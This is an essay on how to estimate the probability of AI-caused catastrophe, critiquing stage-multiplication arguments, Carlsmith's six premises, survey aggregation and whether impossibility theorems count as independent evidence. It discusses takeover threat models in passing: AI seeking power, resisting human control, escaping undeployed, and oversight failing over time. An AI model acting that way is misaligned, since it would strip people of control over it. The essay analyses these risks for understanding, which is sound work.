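Whether people would stop in time depends partly on whether they get a warning. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's, would probably warn them by trying something terrible before it was strong enough to succeed. He gives a 60 per cent chance that people would then shut such systems down. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarised and criticised this view in a reply.

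Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, considers such hopes wishful thinking. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (posted as So8res, 2022), he pointed out that Covid-19 was itself a warning, and that the US government responded by banning private tests and confiscating protective equipment that states had bought. That is a fair reason to doubt the 60 per cent, though one badly handled emergency doesn't prove that people would mishandle the next.

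Safety work could even prevent the accident that would have warned people. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody is alarmed enough to ban further development. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, a ban might have followed. The chance of step 3 therefore depends on how the earlier steps happened.

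Step 4 requires the system to have a reason to act against human survival. Cappelen and colleagues expect conflict because resources are scarce and because people plan to control AI systems, which gives those systems a reason to resist. They also think that treating the systems as partners and giving them rights might make peace more likely. Conflict over resources could plausibly lead to disaster, but both sides survive many conflicts, so this step has its own probability.

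A common objection to step 4 is that an AI would have to want to kill people, and machines don't want anything. The mathematician Timothy Gowers made this his main argument when he debated Yudkowsky in January 2025. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), Gowers described his earlier objections as the kind people think of first and that already have well-known replies. One reply is that an AI needs only to pursue a goal effectively, as a chess program does, and need not feel any desire.

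Step 5 is easy to leave out. A commenter called titotal complained below Soares's post that it took the AI's victory for granted without listing it as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar, since evolution never selected brains for science. He cited the game of Go, where humans last beat the best program only about a year after a computer first beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero surpassed 2,500 years of human play after about 72 hours of playing against itself.

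Bensinger called the Go example a strong hint rather than a proof, and that seems right. Go has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of practice games before a real match. Nobody can rehearse conquering the world this way, though a superintelligence might need much less practice than a Go program.

How much must be shown in steps 4 and 5 also depends on which outcomes count as doom. Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy as failures to survive, but not a future where AI holds political power and leaves people free in their private lives, so an uncontrollable superintelligence could rule for ever without causing doom by their definition.

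### Yampolskiy's argument as a single chain

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reconstructed the arguments about AI that guests made in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Two language models extracted each argument separately, and a third compared their versions with the source and merged them. The researchers also asked the models to fill in premises that speakers had left unsaid. Two people checked 200 of the reconstructions, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196.

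The researchers describe Yampolskiy's case as "a single nested argument" with eight premises. Most are points he makes in other interviews, about perpetual motion, software without bugs, the limits of verification and the lack of a second chance. He also argues that a self-modifying system can store parts of its code elsewhere, so nobody can guarantee its properties. The models added one premise he left unsaid, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

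The conclusion is that the problem of controlling superintelligence is effectively unsolvable in the long run, and that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. This is step 2 of the chain to extinction. The eight premises don't include the claim that an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy humanity, or an estimate of how likely that is.

A single chain is also more fragile than several separate ones. If all eight premises had to be true, and each had a 95 per cent chance given the others before it, the conclusion would have a 66 per cent chance:

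0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

That would be too harsh on Yampolskiy, because some of his premises are illustrations. Someone could reject the comparison with perpetual motion and still accept the argument about bugs. By contrast, Koçak and colleagues found that Yann LeCun reached his optimistic conclusion by three parallel routes, so if one failed, he would still have the other two.

They also compared the two men's premises to find where they part. They call a disagreement a root if it doesn't depend on any of the others, and they found three:

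- **Speed:** will AI become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- **Recovery:** could many well-behaved AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable?
- **Precedent:** people have usually found countermeasures to new technologies, but does that pattern hold for a disaster that allows no recovery?

Four further disagreements follow from the one about speed. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, and none of the listed disagreements is about whether Turing's or Rice's theorem is true. The gap between LeCun's p(doom) of under 0.01 per cent and Yampolskiy's near-certainty therefore comes from disagreements about forecasts and mechanisms.

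This is typical of the debate. Koçak and colleagues compared 7,477 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk. Of the root disagreements they found, 40 per cent were about what causes what, 26 per cent about forecasts, and 19 per cent about current facts. They studied only what guests said on one podcast and did not try to judge who was right, but their results show where the doubt that a p(doom) has to include comes from. If there is a 1 per cent chance that LeCun is right about recovery, and humanity would survive in that case, p(doom) cannot be above 99 per cent.

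### Silver's six stages

Multiplying steps is an obvious way to argue against near-certainty, but Yudkowsky thinks that it usually gives the wrong answer. His standard example, described in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. They were the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each stage:

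0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

Silver concluded that Trump's chance of the nomination was about 2 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75 per cent chance, while multiplying Silver's estimates for the remaining stages gave 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported.

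Yudkowsky objects to the odds given for the later stages, because anyone who had watched Trump win four times should have given him much better than even odds in the next two. He does not say that 2 per cent was necessarily a bad forecast in August 2015, when most people would have been surprised by a Trump victory.

Yudkowsky's main diagnosis is that people multiply unconditional probabilities when they need conditional ones. Suppose that in August 2015 Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, who passes each stage with a probability of 90 per cent, or a weak one, who passes each with a probability of 10 per cent. His chance at any one stage, taken alone, is then 50 per cent. But his chance of passing all six is

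0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27

This is 17 times the probability Silver's method gives, because a candidate who passes several stages is almost certainly the strong one. After four wins, the chance of passing the last two is 81 per cent. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know the rule struggle to adjust their estimates enough when they only imagine the earlier stages rather than see them happen.

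He also thinks that people are reluctant to assign high probabilities. The markets' 75 per cent corresponds to something like an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 per cent chance of winning at the convention. Without a market to back them up, those numbers might have sounded overconfident. If people avoid such numbers, each extra stage lowers the total too much, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more stages.

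The remaining diagnosis is that people overlook alternative routes to an outcome. Trump won so many delegates in Silver's fifth stage that the convention fight Silver had listed as the sixth never happened. A stage doesn't belong in the product if the outcome can happen without it. Yudkowsky concluded that multiplying stages is "a doomed methodology" and recommended that nobody use it.

### Whether the method or the numbers are at fault

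Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid whether or not the events are related, because the rule for "and" is a theorem. The errors Yudkowsky diagnoses are all in the inputs. People use unconditional probabilities where they need conditional ones, choose numbers that are too low, or include stages that aren't necessary.

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had multiplied the chances of everything that would have to go right. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), he replied that he had used conditional probabilities throughout. For example, his estimate of the chance that his cryonics company would fail assumed that society had not already collapsed. He had also looked for alternative routes, but gave the main alternative, reviving the body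 directly, a chance of under 0.1 per cent.

Kaufman accepted part of the criticism. His first version had so many categories of "other" failures that they added up to 75 per cent, which he corrected. He agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprises in a row and then judge the next step as if they had really happened. But he pointed out that two failures don't discredit a method, and that businesses routinely multiply estimates for each stage to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers. He said these predictions are fairly good, and much better than a single guess.

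That example supports the method only where people have data. A shop can count how many visitors put something in their basket and how many of those go on to pay. There are no such counts for superintelligences turning against their makers, so a chain of guesses about AI can't be checked this way.

The dispute between Bentham's Bulldog and Harms shows how the argument goes when the data are missing. The Bulldog gave AI a 90 per cent chance of reaching the point where it could decide to seize power. He then gave a 30 per cent chance that ordinary training would fail to align it, and another 30 per cent that better methods would fail as well. He put the chance that people would not shut it down after a near miss at 40 per cent, and the chance that it could defeat humanity at 80 per cent:

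0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

The Bulldog knew about the fallacy and said that he had conditioned each estimate on the earlier failures. Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but replied that people who say they are conditioning may not be doing it properly. He objected in particular to relying on a vague sense of uncertainty at each step. Someone using that method could give humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years and arrive at a 63 per cent chance of doom.

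Harms also listed routes that the five stages miss. People might misuse an AI that obeys them, a risk the Bulldog had counted separately at 8 per cent. One hostile system might hold humanity hostage even if most others were friendly, or people might gradually lose influence without a seizure of power.

The Bulldog's total is sensitive to small changes in his five numbers. Moving each by between 5 and 20 points towards doom gives 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 13 per cent, which is five times his answer of 2.6 per cent. Harms therefore has good reason to distrust that answer, but 13 per cent is still much closer to it than to Yampolskiy's figure.

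### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind is a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely AI was to seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands what power over people would let it do. Carlsmith split the question into six premises, and Soares later gave his own quick estimates for each.

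| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power in harmful ways | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
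| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **69%** |

About a year later Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 per cent, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report. The gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates comes mainly from two rows, the difficulty of alignment and the loss of human power, which together account for a factor of more than five.

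Soares argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the format had lowered Carlsmith's answer. He wrote that people who want to seem reasonable give each step about even odds. Six steps then produce 1.6 per cent and three steps produce 12.5 per cent, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's answer of 5 per cent is between the two.

Soares tested the effect on himself. Carlsmith had also written a version with only three premises, for which Soares's estimates were 85, 95 and 95 per cent:

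Three premises: 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Six premises: 0.85 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 1 ≈ 0.69

Answering six questions instead of three lowered the same person's probability estimate for the same catastrophe by eight percentage points. Soares believed both totals were too low, partly because some routes to catastrophe fall outside the premises. For instance, an AI that nobody intended to deploy might escape.

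Carlsmith had tried to guard against bias by restating his argument in terms of survival. Humanity survives if any one of the premises is false, which gives a 95 per cent chance of survival. Soares replied that this doesn't help, because a list joined by "or" has the opposite bias. With even odds on six items, it produces 63 chances out of 64. He suggested comparing the chain for catastrophe with a chain for survival. Perhaps humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture:

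0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.225

These were only sample numbers, but they sound no more extreme than Carlsmith's and give a 77.5 per cent chance of disaster. Carlsmith found the example helpful but objected that it assumes survival needs all three conditions, when people might survive with less time if the problem were easy enough. The argument that control needs every tool has the same weakness.

Carlsmith's general answer was that some claims require more separate things to be true than others. The prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterward, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you has three unlikely parts, and multiplying their probabilities is correct. If a hidden cause links the parts, such as Trump being an effective campaigner, the forecaster should make that cause a premise and estimate its probability directly. In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential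 risk from power seeking AI*, he accepted that multiplying stages has dangers, but warned that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things it requires.

Soares's 2022 post used the survival chain to argue for a p(doom) above 90 per cent within our lifetimes. In his model, humanity survives only if many things go right. For example, researchers have to see every lethal problem far enough ahead to solve it, and organisations have to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure. Leading developers also have to avoid a race and keep dangerous technology from leaking. He admitted that some of these conditions trade off against each other, since a good enough technical solution might make good coordination unnecessary.

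He also raised the obvious objection that multiplying the requirements for survival should make doom look too likely, just as multiplying stages makes it look too unlikely. He agreed that the requirements are correlated, because a competent civilisation would meet many of them and an incompetent one would miss many. So listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence.

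The possibility that humanity becomes much more competent about AI limits how high p(doom) can be. If there is a 4 per cent chance of this happening, and a 50 per cent chance of survival if it does, then p(doom) is at most 98 per cent, however many problems are added to the list.

### How the same survey gives 1.6 and 18.7 per cent

A health economist named Bates used Carlsmith's structure to argue that most estimates are too high. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a forecasting contest, Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for their own probabilities. They assumed that somebody would invent AGI, and considered only catastrophes from an AI that nobody controls. Multiplying the average answer at each of the six steps gives

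0.972 × 0.728 × 0.625 × 0.851 × 0.570 × 0.872 ≈ 0.187

Bates's headline figure of 1.6 per cent comes from the same answers. Bates had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six, and repeat this 5,000 times. The 1.6 per cent is the geometric mean of the results, which is the 5,000th root of their product. About half of the results were below 3 per cent, and about one in 20 were 50 per cent or higher.

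Low answers have a large effect on a product. If someone gives one step a 10 per cent chance, the total can't exceed 10 per cent, and a 100 per cent answer elsewhere doesn't make up for it. Bates is right that many combinations therefore give a low risk. But the geometric mean of these risks isn't the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 81 per cent:

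Geometric mean: √(0.01 × 0.81) = 0.09

Probability of catastrophe: 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41

Out of 200 such cases, 100 of each kind, one would expect 82 catastrophes, or 41 per cent, so the ordinary average gives the right answer. When a computer picks the answers for each step independently, the ordinary average of the products should be close to the product of the averages, which is 18.7 per cent. Bates's calculation is therefore useful for showing how widely the risk might vary, but it gives no reason to cut the probability from 18.7 to 1.6 per cent. Bates concedes that people could dispute whether 1.6 per cent represents fair betting odds.

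Picking the answers separately also mixes up the respondents, so one simulated forecast might combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of whether people could contain a hostile AI. If the same people are worried at every step, the average of their individual totals will be higher than 18.7 per cent, for the same reason that Trump's chances were higher than Silver thought. Bates acknowledges this, calling the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

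The survey also provides a small test of Yudkowsky's claim that splitting a risk into stages lowers people's estimates. When Bates asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2 per cent, compared with 18.7 per cent from the six steps. Among the 14 people who described themselves as experts, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 per cent. Both gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky would predict, but correlated answers could also produce them. Either way, using the direct answers raises the experts' estimate by about a third, which leaves it far below 99 per cent.

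### Four layers that must all fail

Cappelen and colleagues instead start with the ways humanity could survive. In their model, doom happens only if all four layers of safety fail: scientific barriers, a ban, safe goals and oversight.

They compare this with tossing up to four weighted coins. Humanity tosses them one at a time, survives as soon as one lands heads, and is destroyed if all four land tails. Each coin's chance of heads is the probability that a layer works if all the earlier ones have failed, so the calculation already uses conditional probabilities. They calculate the probability of destruction for several imaginary people.

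| Imaginary person | Barriers hold | Ban holds | Goals are safe | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is more than 6,500 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each layer differ only by a factor of nine. The method therefore can't settle p(doom), but it shows what someone has to believe to reach a given figure. For instance, an optimist who thinks the first two layers together have an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity must also believe that goals or oversight will save it in 75 per cent of the remaining cases to keep p(doom) at 5 per cent.

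The same test is much harder on near-certainty. For a p(doom) of 99.9 per cent, each of the four layers could have no more than about a one in 4,000 chance of working. For Yampolskiy's conditional figure, only goals and oversight matter:

For 99.9 per cent: each layer works at most about once in 2,000 cases

For 99.999999 per cent: each layer works at most about once in 200 million cases

Cappelen and colleagues do give reasons to expect oversight to fail. Most safety methods depend at some point on a fallible part, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up over the few thousand years they consider. They also doubt that using AI to make AI safer would solve the problem. Even if safety measures usually stayed ahead of AI's abilities, each new ability might bring a dangerous period before those measures caught up, and enough of these periods could make destruction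 likely.

This supports a low chance that oversight would keep working for thousands of years. It gives weaker support to Yampolskiy's estimate if that covers only a century, and it has much less bearing on an AI whose goals are compatible with human survival. After arguing that all four layers face serious problems, Cappelen and colleagues conclude only that p(doom) is significant, "for example at least 5%".

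Critics of multiplying probabilities across stages could object to this model as well, because splitting survival into more stories lowers p(doom). Cappelen and colleagues allow for a fifth category of other ways to survive. If it had a 50 per cent chance of working when the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's risk would fall from 6.25 to about 3.1 per cent. Whether to include it depends on whether such ways exist. They mention a few, including rescue by aliens and a long run of good luck, but 50 per cent is too high for these.

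### What the charge can do for near-certainty

Someone who believes in near-certain doom can cite the multiple-stage fallacy to reject a low product such as the Bulldog's 2.6 per cent. To justify a high p(doom), they still need evidence for a high probability at every step, and each of Yudkowsky's corrections can raise a product by only a limited amount.

Taking account of how the steps are related can raise it a good deal, as it did with Trump, but the chance that several things all happen is never higher than the chance of the least likely one. Suppose the probabilities in the opening example were unconditional, with 90 per cent for superintelligence, 99.999999 per cent for losing control, and 80 per cent for the rest. Without knowing how these are related, one can say only that

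0.70 ≤ P(all of them) ≤ 0.80

Even the most favourable relationship leaves a 20 per cent chance that the chain breaks.

Someone who follows the advice to be less timid about high probabilities still needs evidence to write 95 or 99 per cent. Silver should have given Trump better odds after four victories because he had watched those victories happen. Nobody has watched a superintelligence pass through the early stages of destroying humanity, so there is no comparable record to justify very high numbers for the later stages.

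Alternative routes are more promising, because they add to the total. If the main chain has a 72 per cent chance, other routes could still cause doom in some of the remaining 28 per cent of futures. To bring the total to 99.9 per cent, they would have to do so in 99.6 per cent of those futures:

0.72 + 0.28 × 0.9964 ≈ 0.999

But in the opening example, 10 of those 28 percentage points are futures where nobody builds a superintelligence. The other routes would have to destroy humanity almost every time in those futures too.

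## Results that share premises, and whether they count as independent evidence

Several arguments for doom might together raise its probability to 99.9 per cent, even if no single chain of steps does. Ten witnesses who place the accused at the scene leave much less doubt than one, unless they all got the story from the same newspaper. The dozens of results on Yampolskiy's list could add up in the same way, but only if they are independent, which can mean at least three different things.

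### Three kinds of independence

Two results are logically independent if neither follows from the other. Rice's theorem follows from Turing's theorem on the halting problem, so those two are not independent. Arrow's theorem about voting is independent of both.

Results have independent sources if different people or different methods produced them. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) calls one version of this "ontic independence", in which lines of evidence depend on different materials, assumptions or theories.

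Probabilistic independence is the kind that matters for the arithmetic, and the other two kinds don't guarantee it.

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of two friends, Alex and Jessie, who both predict a thunderstorm. If both heard the same radio forecast, counting both predictions counts the forecast twice. Results that are logically independent can still be dependent as evidence. Rice's and Arrow's theorems have almost nothing in common mathematically, but both lose most of their bearing on doom if controlling an AI doesn't require perfect tools.

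Evidence from unrelated methods can even support a conclusion piece by piece and count against it when combined. In an example from Stegenga and Menon, half of the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla, in California. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60 per cent are blond and 60 per cent have type A blood, while for the other suspects both figures are 40 per cent. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50 to 60 per cent, and a detective who treated them as independent would arrive at 69 per cent. But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40 per cent of the others:

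P(from La Jolla, given both clues) = (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.33

The hair test and the blood test use different methods, but they are not conditionally independent. Two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Multiplying their strengths is safe when this condition holds, but Stegenga and Menon warn that scientists usually can't tell whether it does.

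### Ten arguments or one argument ten times

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. New evidence changes them by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(evidence, if it is false)

An argument doubles the odds of doom if people were twice as likely to come across it in a world heading for doom as in one that isn't. Someone who starts at even odds and meets ten conditionally independent arguments of this strength ends up at

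1 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, or 99.9 per cent

If the ten are versions of one argument, the first doubles the odds and the other nine change nothing:

1 × 2 = 2 to 1, or 67 per cent

Ten papers could support a probability of two in three or near-certainty, depending entirely on how the papers are related.

Philosophers have long looked for a measure of support that gives sensible results as independent evidence accumulates. In *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, Fitelson took some basic requirements from the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and argued that very few measures satisfy them along with a few further constraints. Under the rule for odds, each independent doubling of the odds conveniently counts the same whether it comes first or tenth.

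### What the survey's results rest on

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the 44 results in their survey by the mechanism that makes each task impossible, so it is fairly easy to look for versions of the same argument.

| Mechanism | Results | Source of the impossibility | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 14 | proof and computation cannot settle every question | Rice's theorem, unverifiability, uncontainability |
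| Induction | 13 | limited experience fits many theories | "no free lunch" theorems, unpredictability |
| Indistinguishability | 7 | different causes produce the same data | inferring preferences from behaviour |
| Trade-offs | 5 | desirable properties conflict | Arrow's theorem |
| Intractability | 4 | the task needs too many resources | "no-flattening" theorems |
| Deduction and induction | 1 | both of the first two | physical limits on inference |

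The deductive group matters most to Yampolskiy because it contains unverifiability, uncontainability, unexplainability, incomprehensibility and uncontrollability. Its results are also the most closely related to one another. Brcic and Yampolskiy write that the vast majority of its proofs use a 1969 theorem by the mathematician William Lawvere that unites the liar paradox with the diagonal argument.

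Georg Cantor used a diagonal argument in 1891 to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. The method also works on a small scale:

```
first sequence:     0 1 0
second sequence:    1 1 0
third sequence:     0 0 1

diagonal:           0 1 1
flipped diagonal:   1 0 0
```

The flipped diagonal differs from the first sequence in the first place, from the second in the second place, and so on, so it can't be on the list, however long the list is. Turing's proof about halting uses programs instead of sequences, and the program that does the opposite of whatever `halts` predicts about it corresponds to the flipped diagonal. The case of an AI that can obey the command "Disobey!" only by disobeying it is closely related.

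These theorems also imply one another. If some trustworthy set of axioms could prove every truth about which programs halt, a computer could solve the halting problem by searching through all possible proofs. Turing showed that no computer can solve it, so any trustworthy set of axioms leaves some of these truths unprovable, which is a version of Gödel's theorem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* uses Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary system is safe, and Gödel's to argue that some safe systems have no proof of safety in a given framework. Because the theorems are related, these two barriers to checking an AGI add less evidence than two unrelated barriers would.

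Many entries are applications of a single theorem. Rice's theorem underlies the entries on uncontainability and unverifiability, as well as one on checking whether robots behave ethically and legally, which extends the theorem to robot programs. Newer papers add more applications. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a gate that should approve a new version of an AI agent only if it is strictly better than the old one. It proves that no gate can always decide correctly, and describes this theorem as "close to a restatement of Rice's theorem". A corollary can be very useful because engineers can learn from it where a limit will affect them, but it isn't additional evidence that the limit exists.

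The results in the inductive group are less closely related, but several derive from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats the others across all possible problems. For example, if someone has to guess the answer to a yes-or-no question after seeing the answers to two others, and all eight combinations of answers are equally likely, the third answer is "yes" half the time whatever the first two were. No method of guessing it does better than a coin toss.

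Brcic and Yampolskiy use this reasoning in their own result about deceptive explanations, and so does the proof about reward corruption, in which a learning system receives a misleading signal of how well it is doing. Other inductive entries have different origins. One is a game theory result about rational players who can't predict each other. The survey gives no proof of Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. Yampolskiy's unpredictability result depends instead on the definition of superintelligence. *Impossibility theorems in AI* lists arguments from that definition and from the liar paradox as the two common ways of proving limits on AI.

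The remaining groups are more varied. Arrow's theorem concerns conflicting requirements for a voting system and involves no self-referring program. The result on preferences has a different basis from either. A man who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. His moves fit both accounts, so an observer can't infer his preferences from any number of moves without assuming something about how he plans. Some entries in these groups still overlap. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the uncontrollability of dynamical systems as the "dual" of their unobservability, meaning roughly that each mirrors the other, but the survey lists both. The entry on aligning an AI with many people's goals relies on Arrow's theorem, which has its own entry.

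A resemblance between impossibility results doesn't prove that they share premises. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which describes trade-offs among desirable properties of a language model, compares its results with Gödel's but states that they are neither reductions to his theorems nor corollaries of them. It calls the comparison only a "historical analogy for orientation". Brcic and Yampolskiy likewise fit all five of their mechanisms under one description, a mismatch in size between two things, such as the infinitely many truths and the smaller set of provable ones. This mismatch is a pattern in the proofs, not an assumption that would invalidate all the proofs if it were false.

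### Premises that cut across the groups

Results from different groups can still depend on the same assumption to count as evidence for doom. The most common such assumption is that only perfect performance is enough. The theorems about verification and containment, the argument against explicit control, and Arrow's theorem all rule out only perfection. If less than perfect performance is enough, all of these results become much weaker evidence for doom, even though their proofs have little in common.

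Results from different fields can share a premise, so variety of subject is a poor guide to independence. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), for example, presents "five pillars of impossibility" from geometry, computation, statistics, information theory and the dynamics of training. But it also has a theorem about a "Zero Error Demand", and any pillars that rely on this demand will all fail if people can tolerate a small rate of error.

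Another shared premise is that the worst case is what matters. Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, and Brcic and Yampolskiy note that safety researchers usually model safety as a game against an ideal adversary. Arrow's theorem similarly requires a voting system to handle every possible combination of ballots. But if voters can all place the options on the same line from left to right, and each prefers options closer to their own position, majority voting between pairs of options gives a consistent result. The "no free lunch" theorems average over all problems instead of taking the worst one, but they give as much weight to worlds without any patterns as to worlds like ours.

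Many results also assume that an idealised agent resembles a real one. Turing's machines have unlimited memory, and economists' rational players never make mistakes. Sometimes a proof can do without the idealisation. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that every checker will miss some truth, first for an ideal AI and then for one that can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so its result depends less on this premise. The paper also points out that its theorems don't stop an AI from discovering and proving new scientific truths, and that humans face similar limits.

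The result about preferences depends much less than most on a requirement for perfection. Without extra assumptions, an observer can't tell whether a chess player wanted to win or to lose, which is more serious than falling 1 per cent short of perfection. The result does have a separate premise, that nobody has reliable background knowledge about how people plan. People have plenty of this knowledge in ordinary life, though perhaps not enough to tell a powerful AI exactly what they want.

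### A premise with a 60 per cent chance of being true

Ten results might all depend on one premise, such as the claim that control requires perfect tools. In this invented example the premise has a 60 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each result has an independent 50 per cent chance of defeating control, and if it is false, none of them has any force. Each result alone then has a 30 per cent chance of defeating control. For n results,

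P(at least one defeats control) = 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

| Number of results, at 30% each | If they were independent | If they share the premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 59.9% |
| 44 | 99.99998% | just under 60% |

Someone who judged the results one at a time would give the same answers in both columns. But when the results share the premise, adding more of them cannot raise their joint support above 60 per cent, because all of them are irrelevant in the other 40 per cent of cases.

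The 60 per cent is a limit on what these results can establish, and p(doom) may still be higher for other reasons. If someone would put the chance of disaster at 50 per cent without them, and is certain of disaster if the premise holds, the total is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

Engineers call this problem common-cause failure. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, warns that it can be a major cause of breakdown in systems with many backups. Its examples include the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and a 1985 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the main and auxiliary feedwater supplies both failed.

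Backups help much less when a single cause can disable all of them. If three pumps each fail once in 100 times, independently, all three fail together once in a million times. But if one in ten of each pump's failures comes from something that disables every pump, such as a flood in the pump room, the chance of losing all three is about 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. A fourth pump in the same room would hardly reduce that chance, because the flood would disable it too.

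Arguments for doom back one another up in the same way, since the conclusion survives as long as one of them works. Ten arguments that each have an independent 50 per cent chance of failing give 99.9 per cent. If only a tenth of each argument's chance of failing comes from a cause that they all share, then

P(all ten fail) ≈ 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.45¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

The combined figure drops to 95 per cent, although nine tenths of the doubt about each argument is still its own.

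### Whether agreement can confirm the premise

One objection to holding the premise at 60 per cent is that a long run of impossibility results should perhaps make people more confident in whatever the results share, just as people may reasonably start to trust a doubtful instrument that keeps giving the same reading.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, worked out when this happens. In their model, an instrument either always reports the truth or answers at random. A second positive report from the same instrument supports the hypothesis both directly and by making it less likely that the instrument answers at random. Two positive reports from one instrument can therefore be stronger evidence than one from each of two instruments. For example, suppose each instrument has a one in five chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one says "yes"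 at random one time in five. In a simplified version of the model, two positive reports from separate instruments turn even odds into about 5 to 1, while two from the same instrument turn them into about 7 to 1.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that faulty scientific instruments rarely give random results. In 2011 the OPERA experiment seemed to find neutrinos travelling faster than light, because of a defect in its equipment. More readings with the same defect would have repeated the error. A second experiment, ICARUS, was more informative because it had a different detector. It was still only partly independent, since both experiments used the same neutrino beam from CERN.

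The difference between random errors and constant bias grows with the number of reports. In the next table, the hypothesis starts at even odds, each instrument has a 60 per cent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one has a 50 per cent chance of reporting "yes" whether or not the hypothesis is true. With a constant bias, an unreliable instrument repeats its first answer in every later report.

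| Positive reports | Separate instruments | One instrument, random errors | One instrument, constant bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 1,537 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

Impossibility theorems belong in the last column of the table. A proof that no checker is perfect holds whether or not a good checker would be enough to keep people safe, so another such proof can't test the premise that perfection is necessary. The odds in that column stay at 4 to 1, the same 80 per cent as before, however many reports are added.

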